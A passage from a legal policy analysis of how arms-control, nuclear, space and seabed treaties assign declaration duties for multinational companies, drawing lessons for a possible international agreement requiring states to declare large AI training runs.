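- how far states were able or willing to apply criminal law to their nationals abroad, including companies.

The treaty contains a compromise on each point. For its territory and other places under its jurisdiction, a state must prohibit the banned activities and pass criminal laws against them. For places it controls, it need only "not permit" them. The weaker duty is reasonable because a government may be able to stop work at a base or in an occupied town where it cannot easily extend its ordinary criminal law. Article VII.1 does not use the word "prevent", which appears in both the test-ban treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

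The compromise on nationals abroad is in Article VII.1(c). According to Gestri, the 1990 draft had no rule on the subject, and the 1991 draft added one requiring states to pass criminal laws covering their nationals' acts anywhere, including in states outside the treaty. The rule applied only to natural persons (human beings), and the final text keeps that limit in slightly different wording. A chemist who makes nerve agent abroad commits a crime under the law of their own country, but the treaty does not require that country to have any law against the company that employs them.

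The chairman's summary does not explain why the delegations left companies out, but several reasons are likely. Gestri thought states could reach a consensus only on nationality as a basis for jurisdiction abroad, and they disagreed about the nationality of companies. The pipeline dispute was also less than a decade old. In 1984 a British trade secretary, quoted by Gestri, called American claims of jurisdiction abroad "the most persistent source of tension" between the two countries. That year the Australian ambassador in Washington told members of Congress that such claims had little support in international law. Governments that objected to these claims in export controls were unlikely to write the same principle into a disarmament treaty.

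The United States does not seem to have pressed the point. Gestri cites a Senate hearing in June 1989 at which Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, appeared to rule out applying American sanctions legislation abroad against firms that helped other countries acquire chemical weapons. Criminal law was probably another obstacle. Several European countries, including Germany and Italy, did not hold companies criminally liable at the time, so a duty to pass criminal laws for companies abroad would have been awkward for them. This may be why the summary mentions what states were able, as well as willing, to do.

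The committee's drafts from 1991 and 1992 also show how it moved from controlling objects to controlling places. The August 1991 draft required a state to destroy chemical weapons "in its possession" or under its "[jurisdiction or] control", where the brackets marked words that delegations had not agreed on. The next paragraph, on factories, already referred to places under a state's jurisdiction or control. The brackets remained in the draft that the Conference on Disarmament (1992) issued in January. By August 1992, the paragraph on weapons also referred to places, and the brackets were gone.

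### The gap for companies in non-party states

Gestri called this a gap in the 1991 draft. The draft covered companies only by territory, so a company from a state party could evade the ban by working in a state that had not joined. He considered this a realistic possibility. There had been earlier reports that Western-controlled companies in developing countries, particularly India, had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

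Gestri based his remedy on the distinction between branches and subsidiaries. For branches, which share their company's nationality, he proposed requiring each state party to prohibit all companies formed under its law from doing anything incompatible with the Convention, anywhere in the world. He expected no special objections, because states widely accept nationality as a basis for jurisdiction. He found other bases less suitable. Universal jurisdiction, which lets any state punish piracy or genocide, could not apply because customary law still allowed states to make chemical weapons. Many governments also disputed jurisdiction based on a threat to a state's security or harm to its citizens.

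Foreign subsidiaries were the harder case. Gestri recognised that strict respect for their separate legal personality could defeat the treaty's purpose, and asked whether states should be required to lift the corporate veil to prevent evasion. He cited wartime practice and the peace treaties after both world wars, under which states had looked behind companies to identify enemy property. He gave no definite answer, but thought that states which had opposed American claims in trade would probably not accept them in this treaty.

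*Long Arms and Chemical Arms* (Koplow 1990), an article on extraterritoriality and the draft convention, had examined the same problem a year earlier. Gestri refers to Koplow in discussing an unusual feature of the negotiations. Governments in earlier disputes had argued about whether a state was allowed to apply its law abroad, but here they had to decide how far a state should be obliged to do so. Since a government can't leave an obligation unused as it can a permission, it needs to know the obligation's limits in advance and have the legal power to carry it out.

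Gestri also noted limits on jurisdiction over nationals, citing the British lawyer Ian Brownlie. Brownlie held that a state needs a substantial and genuine connection to the matter, should not interfere in another state's internal affairs, and should not force its nationals abroad to break the law where they live. Such a conflict would rarely arise over nerve agent, because few countries require anyone to make it, but it could easily arise over reporting if the host state treated details of a data centre or its customers as secret.

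The Convention did not adopt Gestri's remedy, and the gap is in one respect wider than he described. He was concerned with banned activities, for which Article VII.1(c) at least allows a state to prosecute its own citizens. Declarations under Article VI.2 depend only on where the activity takes place. If a company from a state party makes a listed chemical for lawful purposes in a non-party state, neither state has to declare the plant, and nobody has committed a crime. Almost every state has since joined the Convention, so this can happen in few places. An agreement on AI might start with far fewer parties, and a developer could then avoid a place-based duty to declare by renting computers in any country that had not joined.

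Gestri's remedy would close much of that gap if it applied to declarations. A developer that rents machines abroad in its own name is carrying out the training run, so its home state could require it to report the run on the same basis as the work of a foreign branch. The remedy would fail if the developer had a subsidiary in a non-party state sign the contract and perform the run. Forming a subsidiary is a cheap and obvious way to avoid a remedy that covers only branches.

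### Treaty laundering through subsidiaries

Dahlitz described how a company could exploit such rules even among states parties, and called the practice "treaty laundering". In her example, a company in state A obtains a licence to export goods with no military use to its subsidiary in state B. Both states are parties to an arms treaty, but B enforces it badly. The subsidiary adds components that make the goods suitable for weapons, and the goods then go to state C, which is not a party. State A licensed only harmless goods, and state B may know nothing about what the subsidiary added. Dahlitz referred to press reports about a very accurate milling machine for Iraq's nuclear programme, to which a foreign subsidiary had added a laser alignment system.

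In another version, state B provides only an office from which staff coordinate supplies from companies in several developed countries. Dahlitz asked whether the suppliers' governments would have a right under the treaty to inquire into that office. The treaties did not answer the question. A training run could be organized the same way, with a small company bringing together hardware, data and staff from different states parties. If each state declared only what happened on its territory, the whole run might not be described in any one declaration.

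She thought it absurd to hold a state responsible for events that it had no legal power to influence, so she argued that a wider duty required wider jurisdiction. She saw no theoretical limit to the jurisdiction that states parties could grant one another by treaty. Where the host state was not a party, she argued that a state acting under a widely supported arms treaty could use every means available at home, even against the host's wishes, as long as it did not infringe the host's territory or political independence. Those means included fines, the loss of government benefits and removal from the companies register. She was willing to include subsidiaries in which a company had a controlling managerial or financial interest.

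Dahlitz's position goes well beyond Gestri's proposal, and the evidence for it is weaker. She relied on a passage in the Barcelona Traction judgment about obligations that states owe to the international community as a whole, such as the prohibition of genocide. The Court did not list arms control among them. She described an emerging consensus in favour of wider jurisdiction, but a few months later the chemical weapons negotiators completed a text that still left out companies abroad. Her point about agreements between states parties is stronger, since it depends only on their consent. An AI agreement could let each party demand reports from its companies' foreign subsidiaries, and a host state that had joined could not then object as European governments did in 1982.

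Dahlitz also proposed that national laws should require citizens, residents and companies to tell the authorities about any treaty breach they learned of. Under such a law, a cloud provider that discovered a customer's undeclared training run would have to report it, whichever state should have declared the run. This duty would help only if the provider could see enough of the customer's work to recognise the breach.

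### National laws that go further than the treaty

Article VII sets a minimum and does not forbid a state to cover companies abroad, although general international law still limits how far it may regulate them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, has told the United Nations that states have some flexibility in how they carry out their obligations, because each must adopt the necessary measures in accordance with its constitution.

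Governments had already argued over those limits in connection with United Nations sanctions. When a sanctions committee asked about Swiss companies that dealt with Southern Rhodesia, Switzerland replied that a state could apply its law only on its own territory. The United Nations Legal Counsel disagreed in a May 1973 memorandum. The Legal Counsel accepted that a state could enforce its law only at home, but maintained that it could regulate its citizens and companies abroad and punish them at home for violations. The Swiss position would rule out Gestri's remedy, while the Legal Counsel's position supports it for companies formed under a state's own law. Neither statement specifically addresses foreign subsidiaries.

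States' practice differed even when they were carrying out the same decision. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council required all states to stop trade with both territories. Dahlitz compares several of the resulting laws. The British order applied to bodies formed under British law, which would include their branches abroad. The American order expressly included the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention foreign subsidiaries, so its scope was narrower than that of the pipeline sanctions. The French financial regulations expressly excluded the foreign branches and subsidiaries of French institutions.

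Laws on chemical weapons differ in a similar way. The British Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 applies its main offences abroad to British nationals and to bodies formed under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. This is close to Gestri's remedy because it covers a British company's branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. The American criminal statute on chemical weapons applies abroad to acts by a "national of the United States", a term from immigration law that fits people better than companies.

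India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, most of which came into force in July 2005, extends much further. It applies to Indian citizens abroad and to "associates, branches or subsidiaries, outside India" of companies registered or incorporated in India. The Act therefore bans a foreign subsidiary of an Indian company from making, holding or transferring chemical weapons, even in a country that has not joined the Convention. The Act does not define "associate". In business, the word often means a company in which another holds a substantial minority of the shares, so the Act may cover firms that no Indian company controls.

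Section 12 of the Act also lets India's National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW, call on any person for declarations about listed chemicals, once or at regular intervals, and it prohibits knowingly giving false information. Together with the rule on foreign subsidiaries, this seems to let the Authority ask an Indian-owned plant in another country for a report. The Authority need not pass the report on, because section 8 requires it to submit only the declarations that the Convention demands, and those do not include plants abroad. India could therefore learn about a plant that does not appear in the international register. A treaty on training runs could prevent this by requiring each state to forward what its companies report from abroad, whether or not the host state has joined.

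Getting proof from another country is also difficult. Germany amended its War Weapons Control Act in November 1990 to punish anyone who intentionally or through gross negligence promoted the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons anywhere. German prosecutors also brought a case against directors and employees of two firms accused of supplying Iraq. According to Dahlitz, the best evidence came from United Nations inspectors who had entered Iraqi sites after the Gulf War, and the United Nations refused to let them present it in court. The Indian Authority would face a similar problem if a foreign plant ignored its requests. Section 10 allows it to order a business to close or cut off its electricity and water, but only in India. For a plant abroad, it would have to put pressure on the Indian company, which might hold too few shares in an associate to make it comply.

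## Chemical and nuclear declarations in practice since 1997

### Declaring the plants of a chemical group

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, so states have been declaring chemical plants by location for almost thirty years. Many of those plants belong to multinational groups. Suppose a German company owns a plant in Germany and, through local subsidiaries, plants in Texas and Brazil. It also has a sales company in Switzerland.

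States declare each plant site separately. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) repeats the definition of a plant site as one or more plants in one locality under "one operational control", together with shared facilities such as offices, laboratories and waste treatment. Two companies with neighbouring plants in a chemical park would normally have two sites, as would one company with plants in two towns.

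The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few civilian uses. Schedule 2 chemicals go into products such as flame retardants and printing ink, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk for plastics and resins. A site needs a Schedule 2 declaration if a plant there makes, processes or consumes more than a set amount in a year, between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne depending on the chemical. The threshold for making a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes. If the Texas plant exceeds a threshold, its declaration goes through these steps:

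1. The plant's owner, operator or senior manager files a form with the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce. The rule is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*.
2. The American government sends the site's details to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It must also declare planned production at least 60 days before a year begins.
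3. The OPCW adds the site to its records and may inspect it if its output exceeds a second, higher threshold. For Schedule 2 sites that threshold is ten times the first, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies.

The Brazilian authority does the same for the plant in Brazil, and the German authority for the plants in Germany. The American regulations apply to "all persons and facilities located in the United States", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. They therefore cover the German-owned plant in Texas but not an American-owned plant in Germany.

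No state declares the group as a whole. The Convention's Verification Annex (Federation of American Scientists copy) requires the name of the site and of "the owner, company, or enterprise operating it". For the Texas plant, that can be the local subsidiary, and the government does not have to name the ultimate parent. The OPCW's staff could try to identify the group's subsidiaries by company name, but they would miss any that used a different name.

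The system works well when a plant changes owners. Suppose the German group sells the Texas plant in June. Under the American rules in the eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations, the buyer can report for the whole year, or the buyer and seller can each report for the months they owned it. The plant stays in the American declaration whatever the buyer's nationality.

The chemical declaration system also works on a large scale. The OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries at the end of 2024. Britain's national authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. But only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities in 2024 met the deadline.

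Inspections give some idea of how accurate the site declarations are. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024. Inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration in 108 cases, and three times an incorrect declaration led them to a site they had no right to inspect. But they recorded no "uncertainties", the category for unresolved doubts about a site.

The thresholds apply to plants and countries but not to corporate groups, which is a weakness of the system. If the German group made 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at one plant in each of three countries, it would make 75 tonnes in all, and no state would have to declare any of the plants. The chemical would not appear in a country's declared totals either, unless other producers there took the total above 30 tonnes. A developer could likewise divide a training run among data centres in several countries. An AI agreement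 that copied the plant-site rule would need someone to add up the parts of each run.

### Trade between countries and inside a group

Alongside the site declarations, each state submits national totals. For every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical above the threshold, it reports how much the whole country made, imported and exported in the year, with separate import and export figures for each trading partner. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it also reports the amounts processed and consumed. The OPCW does not require information on individual companies or shipments in these totals.

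Governments need company data to calculate the national totals of chemical imports and exports that they declare. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to this part of the declarations, states that every importer and exporter of these chemicals must report any quantity to the national authority. American trading companies report to the Bureau of Industry and Security if their trade exceeds certain thresholds. The bureau adds their figures to the national total but does not pass on their details, so the OPCW does not learn about companies that only trade.

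Shipments within a corporate group count in the same way as sales to unrelated companies. The American regulations treat a movement between two divisions of one company as a domestic transfer if both are in the United States, and any movement to or from a facility abroad as an export or import. If the Texas plant sends 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to its sister plant in Brazil, the United States should report an export of 100 tonnes and Brazil an import of the same amount. The OPCW can check these two figures against each other, which it cannot do for production.

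The group's structure can still confuse the officials who fill in the forms. If the Swiss sales company sends the bill, a Brazilian official who works from the invoice may record an import from Switzerland, while the United States records an export to Brazil. The OPCW then has an American export with no matching Brazilian import, and a Brazilian import with no matching Swiss export.

States tried to prevent this with the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008). Until then they had no agreed definition of "import" or "export". The guidelines define both as the physical movement of a chemical between places under different states' jurisdiction or control. The importing state names the country that dispatched the goods, and the exporting state names the intended destination. Neither names countries the goods only pass through. The *Declarations Handbook*'s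 checklist for companies adds that they should not name the country where the seller has its offices if the goods came from somewhere else. The guidelines are voluntary and let each state decide how to collect its data.

### Mismatches between exporters' and importers' figures

According to the OPCW, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals to one another for 2023. Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those (70%), involving 89 states, showed a discrepancy. The proportion has changed little in recent years. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers (71%) for 2019 and describes the rates in earlier years as consistent with that. Most of the larger transfers still went unmatched after the guidelines of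 2008.

A "transfer" in these figures appears to be a year's total of one chemical between two countries, not a single shipment. The OPCW counts a discrepancy when the two governments' figures differ by more than the threshold for that chemical, so a difference of 25 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical does not count. But one mistake can produce two discrepancies, as happened with the Swiss invoice.

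The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) and the *Declarations Handbook* list the known causes:

- typing errors, and confusion between kilograms and tonnes or between decimal points and commas;
- wrong identification of a chemical, often because two have similar names;
- shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, so that the two states report them in different years;
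- different national rules for mixtures, where one state reports a weak mixture and the other does not;
- goods that pass through free ports without the host state's knowledge;
- a trader and its customer both reporting the same import;
- weak national laws, and companies that do not know they have to report.

The guidance lists typing and unit errors among the most frequent causes but does not give the number of discrepancies due to each cause. In one of its examples, two states apply the same rule and still declare different amounts. Each requires a company to report trade in a Schedule 2 chemical only if that company trades at least a tonne. Several exporters fall below the limit, so their government declares only 1.2 tonnes. The importers are larger, and their government declares 2.6 tonnes for the same trade. The correct method is to add up all the companies' trade before comparing the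 total with the threshold.

When two governments' trade declarations do not match, the OPCW writes to both. They are supposed to check their records, go back to the companies and consult each other, but some governments cannot legally show another government their companies' trade data. The OPCW therefore gives each discrepancy a reference key, so that the governments can discuss it without revealing secrets. It can assign the key only after finding the discrepancy, because the declarations give national totals, which do not identify individual shipments.

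Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. The Convention requires both governments to give notice of each transfer, normally at least 30 days ahead. American companies must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security 45 days ahead, except for tiny medical samples of one toxin. A notice for each transfer gives the two governments a common event to report, but this is probably not the only reason for the better record, because these transfers are also few and governments watch them closely.

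Large training runs would be few enough to handle in this way. The registry could assign each run a number before it starts, which both the host state and the developer's state could use. If the two states reported only yearly totals of computing power, they would probably repeat many of the mismatches found in chemical declarations. One state might count the chips' theoretical capacity and the other the FLOP the run actually used. They might also assign the same run to different years if it lasted from November to February.

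The figures show that cooperative governments often report the same lawful trade differently, but the 70% figure is not a forecast for AI. Much of it comes from mixtures, chemical names and customs codes, which have no close equivalent in computing. It also does not measure cheating, because a smuggled shipment that neither government noticed would produce no discrepancy. Nor do the figures show whether states can agree on a company's nationality, since the trade rule is based on the movement of goods instead.

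### Research under the Additional Protocol

A training run is in some ways more like research than chemical manufacturing, because it produces information rather than a physical good. The closest precedent for declaring research is the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved in May 1997. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, despite having an ordinary safeguards agreement, had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in reactors or bombs. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, so they can miss work that uses none, such as designing and testing an empty centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium. States that adopt the protocol must also declare certain research of this kind, and about 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force.

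Under Article 2.a(i) of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, a state must describe nuclear fuel cycle research "carried out anywhere", and give its location, if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls the research or has it done on its behalf. The fuel cycle includes enrichment, fuel manufacture, reactors and the treatment of spent fuel, but the protocol excludes basic and theoretical scientific research. The duty to declare depends on the state's involvement, so if the Dutch government pays a Canadian laboratory to test a new centrifuge, the Netherlands must declare the work.

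National governments must declare research themselves even in the European Union, where Euratom, the European atomic energy community, keeps the accounts of nuclear material. Under the protocol for Euratom members without nuclear weapons, published by the IAEA, Euratom declares some information about material, while each state declares the research covered by Article 2.a(i). This division is sensible because a ministry knows which projects it pays for. It also means that two governments funding the same laboratory must both declare it.

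Article 2.b(i) covers research inside a state's territory in which that state has no such involvement. It applies mainly to private companies, but also to projects that a foreign government pays for. It is narrower than Article 2.a(i) and covers only enrichment, reprocessing (the recovery of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel) and the processing of certain highly radioactive waste. The duty is also weaker, because the state must only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. This is probably because a government may have no legal power to question a company about research the company pays for itself.

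The table applies both provisions to four projects, assuming that the host state has no involvement in any of them.

| Project | Duty of the funder's home state | Duty of the host state, if it has a protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A government pays for enrichment research abroad | must declare it | reasonable effort |
| A company pays for enrichment research at home | reasonable effort | same state |
| A company pays for enrichment research abroad | none | reasonable effort |
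| A company pays for reactor research abroad | none | none |

A company's home state therefore doesn't have to declare the company's private research abroad under either provision. If a Dutch company pays for enrichment research at a subsidiary in a country without a protocol, neither government has to declare it to the IAEA. If the subsidiary works on reactors, neither has to declare the research even if both countries have protocols. Using a branch instead of a subsidiary makes no difference, because Article 2.a(i) depends on the state's involvement, not the company's nationality.

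States with nuclear weapons have negotiated narrower versions. In the protocol published by the UK government (2024), Article 2.a(i) applies only to research done for, in cooperation with, or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. It is meant to detect help for other countries' programmes, so Britain does not have to declare purely domestic research under it. An AI agreement with a similar exception for the leading AI powers would miss most of the training runs it was meant to record.

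As it stands, Article 2.a(i) would cover few training runs. It would require a state to declare a run that its defence ministry paid for on rented computers abroad, but private companies pay for most of the largest runs. The words "specifically authorised" could widen its coverage considerably. If a state required its developers to get a licence for each large run, wherever the computers were, it would have authorised the run and would have to declare it. Nobody would have to decide whether the state controlled the company. The home state would still need a rule on which developers had to apply for a licence, and a foreign subsidiary could revive the dispute about jurisdiction.

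Declaring research abroad also does not guarantee inspectors access to the laboratory. The protocol requires a state to give the IAEA access to the research locations it declares or, if it cannot, to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. If the laboratory is in another country, the funding state might be able to offer only documents and interviews with its own officials.

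### Urenco's plants in four countries

The enrichment company Urenco shows how nuclear safeguards treat a multinational group. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the venture under a treaty signed at Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares, and two German energy companies, E.ON and RWE, own the rest. The parent company is English and has its head office near London. The group has enrichment plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico, where an American subsidiary began production in 2010.

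No single state reports to the IAEA for the whole group. The plants at Almelo and Gronau send their accounts of nuclear material to the European Commission, which reports to the IAEA for Euratom. Capenhurst did the same until Britain left Euratom, and it now reports to Britain's nuclear regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the plant in New Mexico, and the American government makes any declaration to the IAEA. Britain does not declare the New Mexico plant, although the parent company is English and the British government owns a third of the company.

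A plant's location also affects how strict its safeguards are. The Netherlands and Germany must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material because they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain accept them voluntarily. The American government decides which civilian plants are eligible, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. Urenco uses much the same centrifuge technology at every plant, so the differences come from the host states' obligations. A developer that ran identical clusters in several countries could face similar differences if an AI agreement gave some parties lighter duties.

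The duty to declare research is harder to assign than the duty to declare material. Suppose that Urenco paid for tests of a new centrifuge in New Mexico. The Dutch government would have to declare them under Article 2.a(i) if it "controlled" the research, but the protocol does not define control. The government owns only a third of Urenco's shares, but it also supervises the company through a joint committee with Britain and Germany that helps decide where the technology may go. It could reasonably argue either that it controls the research or that it does not.

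When Urenco planned to build a plant in the United States, the three governments supplemented American safeguards by signing a treaty with the United States in 1992. It restricts the technology to peaceful purposes and protects the secret designs. The American government is responsible for the plant and its uranium, while the European governments keep a say over the technology they allowed Urenco to take there. An AI developer's home state could negotiate similar terms for model weights before letting the developer train abroad, and leave the host state to declare the computers.

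## One named state for each operator in space, seabed and aviation treaties

A rule based on location works for a chemical plant because a state governs the ground under the plant. No state governs a satellite's orbit or the middle of the Pacific, where a mining ship may work, and an airline may cross a dozen countries in a day, so treaties on these activities identify a state in other ways. The space rule depends on who took part in the launch, the seabed rule on which governments agreed to sponsor the company, and the aviation rule on a code that airlines put in their flight plans.

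### Launching states and the United Nations register

Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 makes each state party responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. "The appropriate State Party" must authorise and continuously supervise these companies. The treaty does not define "appropriate", so a company formed in one country that controls its satellites from another could have two appropriate states, and each might leave the work to the other.

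The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, uses a more exact term. A state is a launching state if it does any of four things:

- it launches the object;
- it procures the launch, for example by ordering and paying for it;
- the launch takes place from its territory;
- the launch takes place from its facility, such as a base in another country.

A launching state must enter a space object in a national register and send the United Nations the object's identity, date and place of launch, basic orbit and general function. If a launch has several launching states, Article II.2 of the Registration Convention requires them to decide jointly which one will register the object, but it sets no deadline and does not provide for a failure to agree.

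States have a financial reason to avoid registering space objects. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Only a launching state can register an object, so a government that registers one accepts that it may have to pay.

### Two satellites delivered in orbit

The communications satellites NSS-7 and NSS-6 went into orbit in April and December 2002. According to the EJIL Blog's *Lost in Space?*, the American company Lockheed Martin built them for New Skies, a Dutch company, and the French company Arianespace launched them from French territory. New Skies became the owner only once they were in orbit, and none of the three states registered them.

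The United Nations listed both satellites in its online index as "for Netherlands", in brackets that marked the information as unofficial. In the *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (United Nations, 2003), the Dutch government objected that it was not a launching state, because people outside Dutch jurisdiction or control had launched the satellites and positioned them before New Skies took delivery. It accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI, and so supervised two satellites that, on its own reading, it had no duty to register.

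An EJIL Blog post disputes this reading, arguing that New Skies in effect procured the launch of the satellites because it had ordered them and accepted delivery. The weak point is that the Convention refers to a *state* that procures a launch, and the Dutch government bought nothing. The post acknowledges that it is unsettled whether a private customer's order makes its home state a launching state. The Dutch position has since broadened. In 2024 the Kingdom of the Netherlands told a United Nations subcommittee that a state's responsibility for a company's satellite does not make it liable for damage if the company asked for a launch from another country. That would cover a company that arranged the launch itself, as well as one that took delivery in orbit.

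The Netherlands disclosed the satellites in a national registry with two parts, described in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2009). One part is for objects that it registers with the United Nations, and the other is for objects that it supervises but did not launch. NSS-7 went into the second part. The Dutch government reported the satellite's retirement in January 2024, after more than 21 years in orbit, but the entry quoted in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles* (2024) still gave "No" for United Nations registration.

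A sale can also make a satellite's entry misleading about its operator, even if the launch details are accurate. The United States had registered another satellite, Intelsat K, which was later transferred to New Skies while in orbit. In the United Nations' *Renseignements fournis conformément au Traité sur les principes* (2009), the Dutch government reported that the satellite had left its working orbit by August 2002. For almost seven years, the index had listed it in that orbit under the United States.

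An AI developer could take delivery of a model in much the same way. Suppose a Dutch company pays an American contractor to train a model on computers in France and receives only the finished weights. The Netherlands could argue that nobody under its jurisdiction carried out the run, the United States could argue that its company only provided a service, and France could argue that it only hosted the machines. To prevent this, an AI agreement would have to specify whether ordering a training run counts as conducting it, and whether a private company's order counts as an order from its state.

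### How states choose who registers

About 91% of launched satellites have been registered (15,550 of almost 17,000), according to *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the United Nations space office, UNOOSA. This figure is weak evidence about multinational cases, because a large share of recent satellites belong to SpaceX, an American company that launches its own satellites from American territory.

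The office gathered answers from 46 states and the European Space Agency. Many of these governments registered a satellite if a company under their authority controlled it. Others gave weight to ownership, finance or a national licence. Some refused to register a satellite unless they were a launching state, regardless of who controlled it. One reason they gave for leaving satellites unregistered was that they expected another state to register them. Some states with launch sites had reluctantly registered foreign satellites as a last resort, to avoid what officials call an "orphan satellite".

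The more dependable solutions take effect before launch. Some governments will not authorise a launch until the states involved have agreed who will register the satellite, and some launch companies ask for assurance that they have agreed. Operators have also tried to register satellites themselves, but UNOOSA does not accept filings from companies, universities or national space agencies as valid, and sends them to their government's diplomatic mission.

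The UN General Assembly tried to fill the gaps in 2007 with a non-binding resolution, *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008). Under the resolution, if the states involved in a launch have not agreed which of them will register an object, the state that provided the launch site should contact the others. For joint launches, the resolution favours registration by the state responsible for the object's operation under Article VI. It also suggests that if a satellite with no state of registry changes hands, the state now responsible could report the new operator.

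The EJIL Blog proposes a default rule that the state providing the launch site must register the satellite unless another launching state agrees to do so. Under this rule, France would have made Arianespace demand proof of registration from Lockheed Martin, which would have demanded it from New Skies, which would have gone to the Dutch government. The author expects the proposal to fail as an amendment, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it and those with launch sites would probably refuse. A new AI agreement could include such a default from the start and apply it to the state that hosts the computers.

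Naming a default state does not help if that state refuses to report. Russia was clearly the state that had to declare its military satellites, but in December 2026 it told the United Nations that it would stop doing so, according to *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026). The article describes this as a violation of the 50-year-old agreement.

### Sponsors for seabed mining

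The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 treats minerals on the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Companies need a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body in Jamaica, to explore for them or mine them. They can get one only if a state party sponsors them. Annex III, Article 4 determines which:

- the state party of which the applicant is a national must sponsor it;
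- if the applicant has more than one nationality, as a consortium may, all the states parties involved must sponsor it;
- if another state party or its nationals "effectively" control the applicant, both that state and the state of nationality must sponsor it.

Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, sponsored applications by private companies in 2008. Nauru worried that a mining accident could cost it more than it could pay, and proposed that the Authority seek legal advice. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave its advisory opinion in February 2011.

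The judges described the sponsor's main duty as due diligence. A sponsor must make every reasonable effort to ensure the company complies, but does not guarantee that it will. It has to pass laws, supervise the company and be able to enforce the rules. A contract with the company is not enough. Sponsors also have direct duties, such as assisting the Authority, taking precautions against environmental harm and making sure the company assesses its environmental impact. A sponsor must pay for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. If the sponsor did everything required and the company has no money, some damage may go uncompensated.

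If an AI agreement adopted the same standard, a state with sound reporting laws would not breach the agreement merely because a developer hid a training run. A state would be in breach if it had no such laws and relied on the developer's promise to report.

The Chamber held that sponsoring states generally have the same duties, whether rich or poor. It reasoned that if developing countries had lower standards, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there and obtain those countries' nationality and sponsorship in the hope of lighter regulation. The judges warned against the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", an allusion to the flags of convenience that shipowners use.

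### The Metals Company

One of the sponsored companies was Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed a 15-year exploration contract in 2011. It now belongs to The Metals Company, a Vancouver-based group whose parent was formed under Canadian law. The group also owns Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors. Nauru and Tonga are each responsible for the subsidiary formed under their law, but Canada has sponsored neither subsidiary.

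In April 2025 the group's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under a 1980 statute for permission to mine the deep seabed. The United States never joined the Convention and regards mining beyond national waters as a freedom of the high seas. The statute covers any company formed under American law, so TMC USA could apply even though its parent is Canadian. It did not need a sponsor. Its application included seabed that NORI's contract also covered.

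The Authority then asked its technical committee to look into possible breaches by existing contractors. In June 2026 NORI sued the Authority at the Tribunal in Hamburg, alleging a breach of due process and asking the Tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling NORI's contract, which was up for renewal in July (Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). Because NORI and TMC USA are separate legal persons, the Authority faced a problem familiar from Barcelona Traction. To hold TMC USA's application against NORI, the Authority would have to show that NORI took part in the application or disregard the separation between the two companies.

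In August, The Metals Company announced that the US agency NOAA had published TMC USA's combined application for exploration and mining (*NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). On 30 September, two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application without publishing the supporting documents. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, those documents included information on whether TMC USA was legally eligible for a licence (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In early November, The Metals Company expected a decision on both the licence and the mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

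### What "effective control" means

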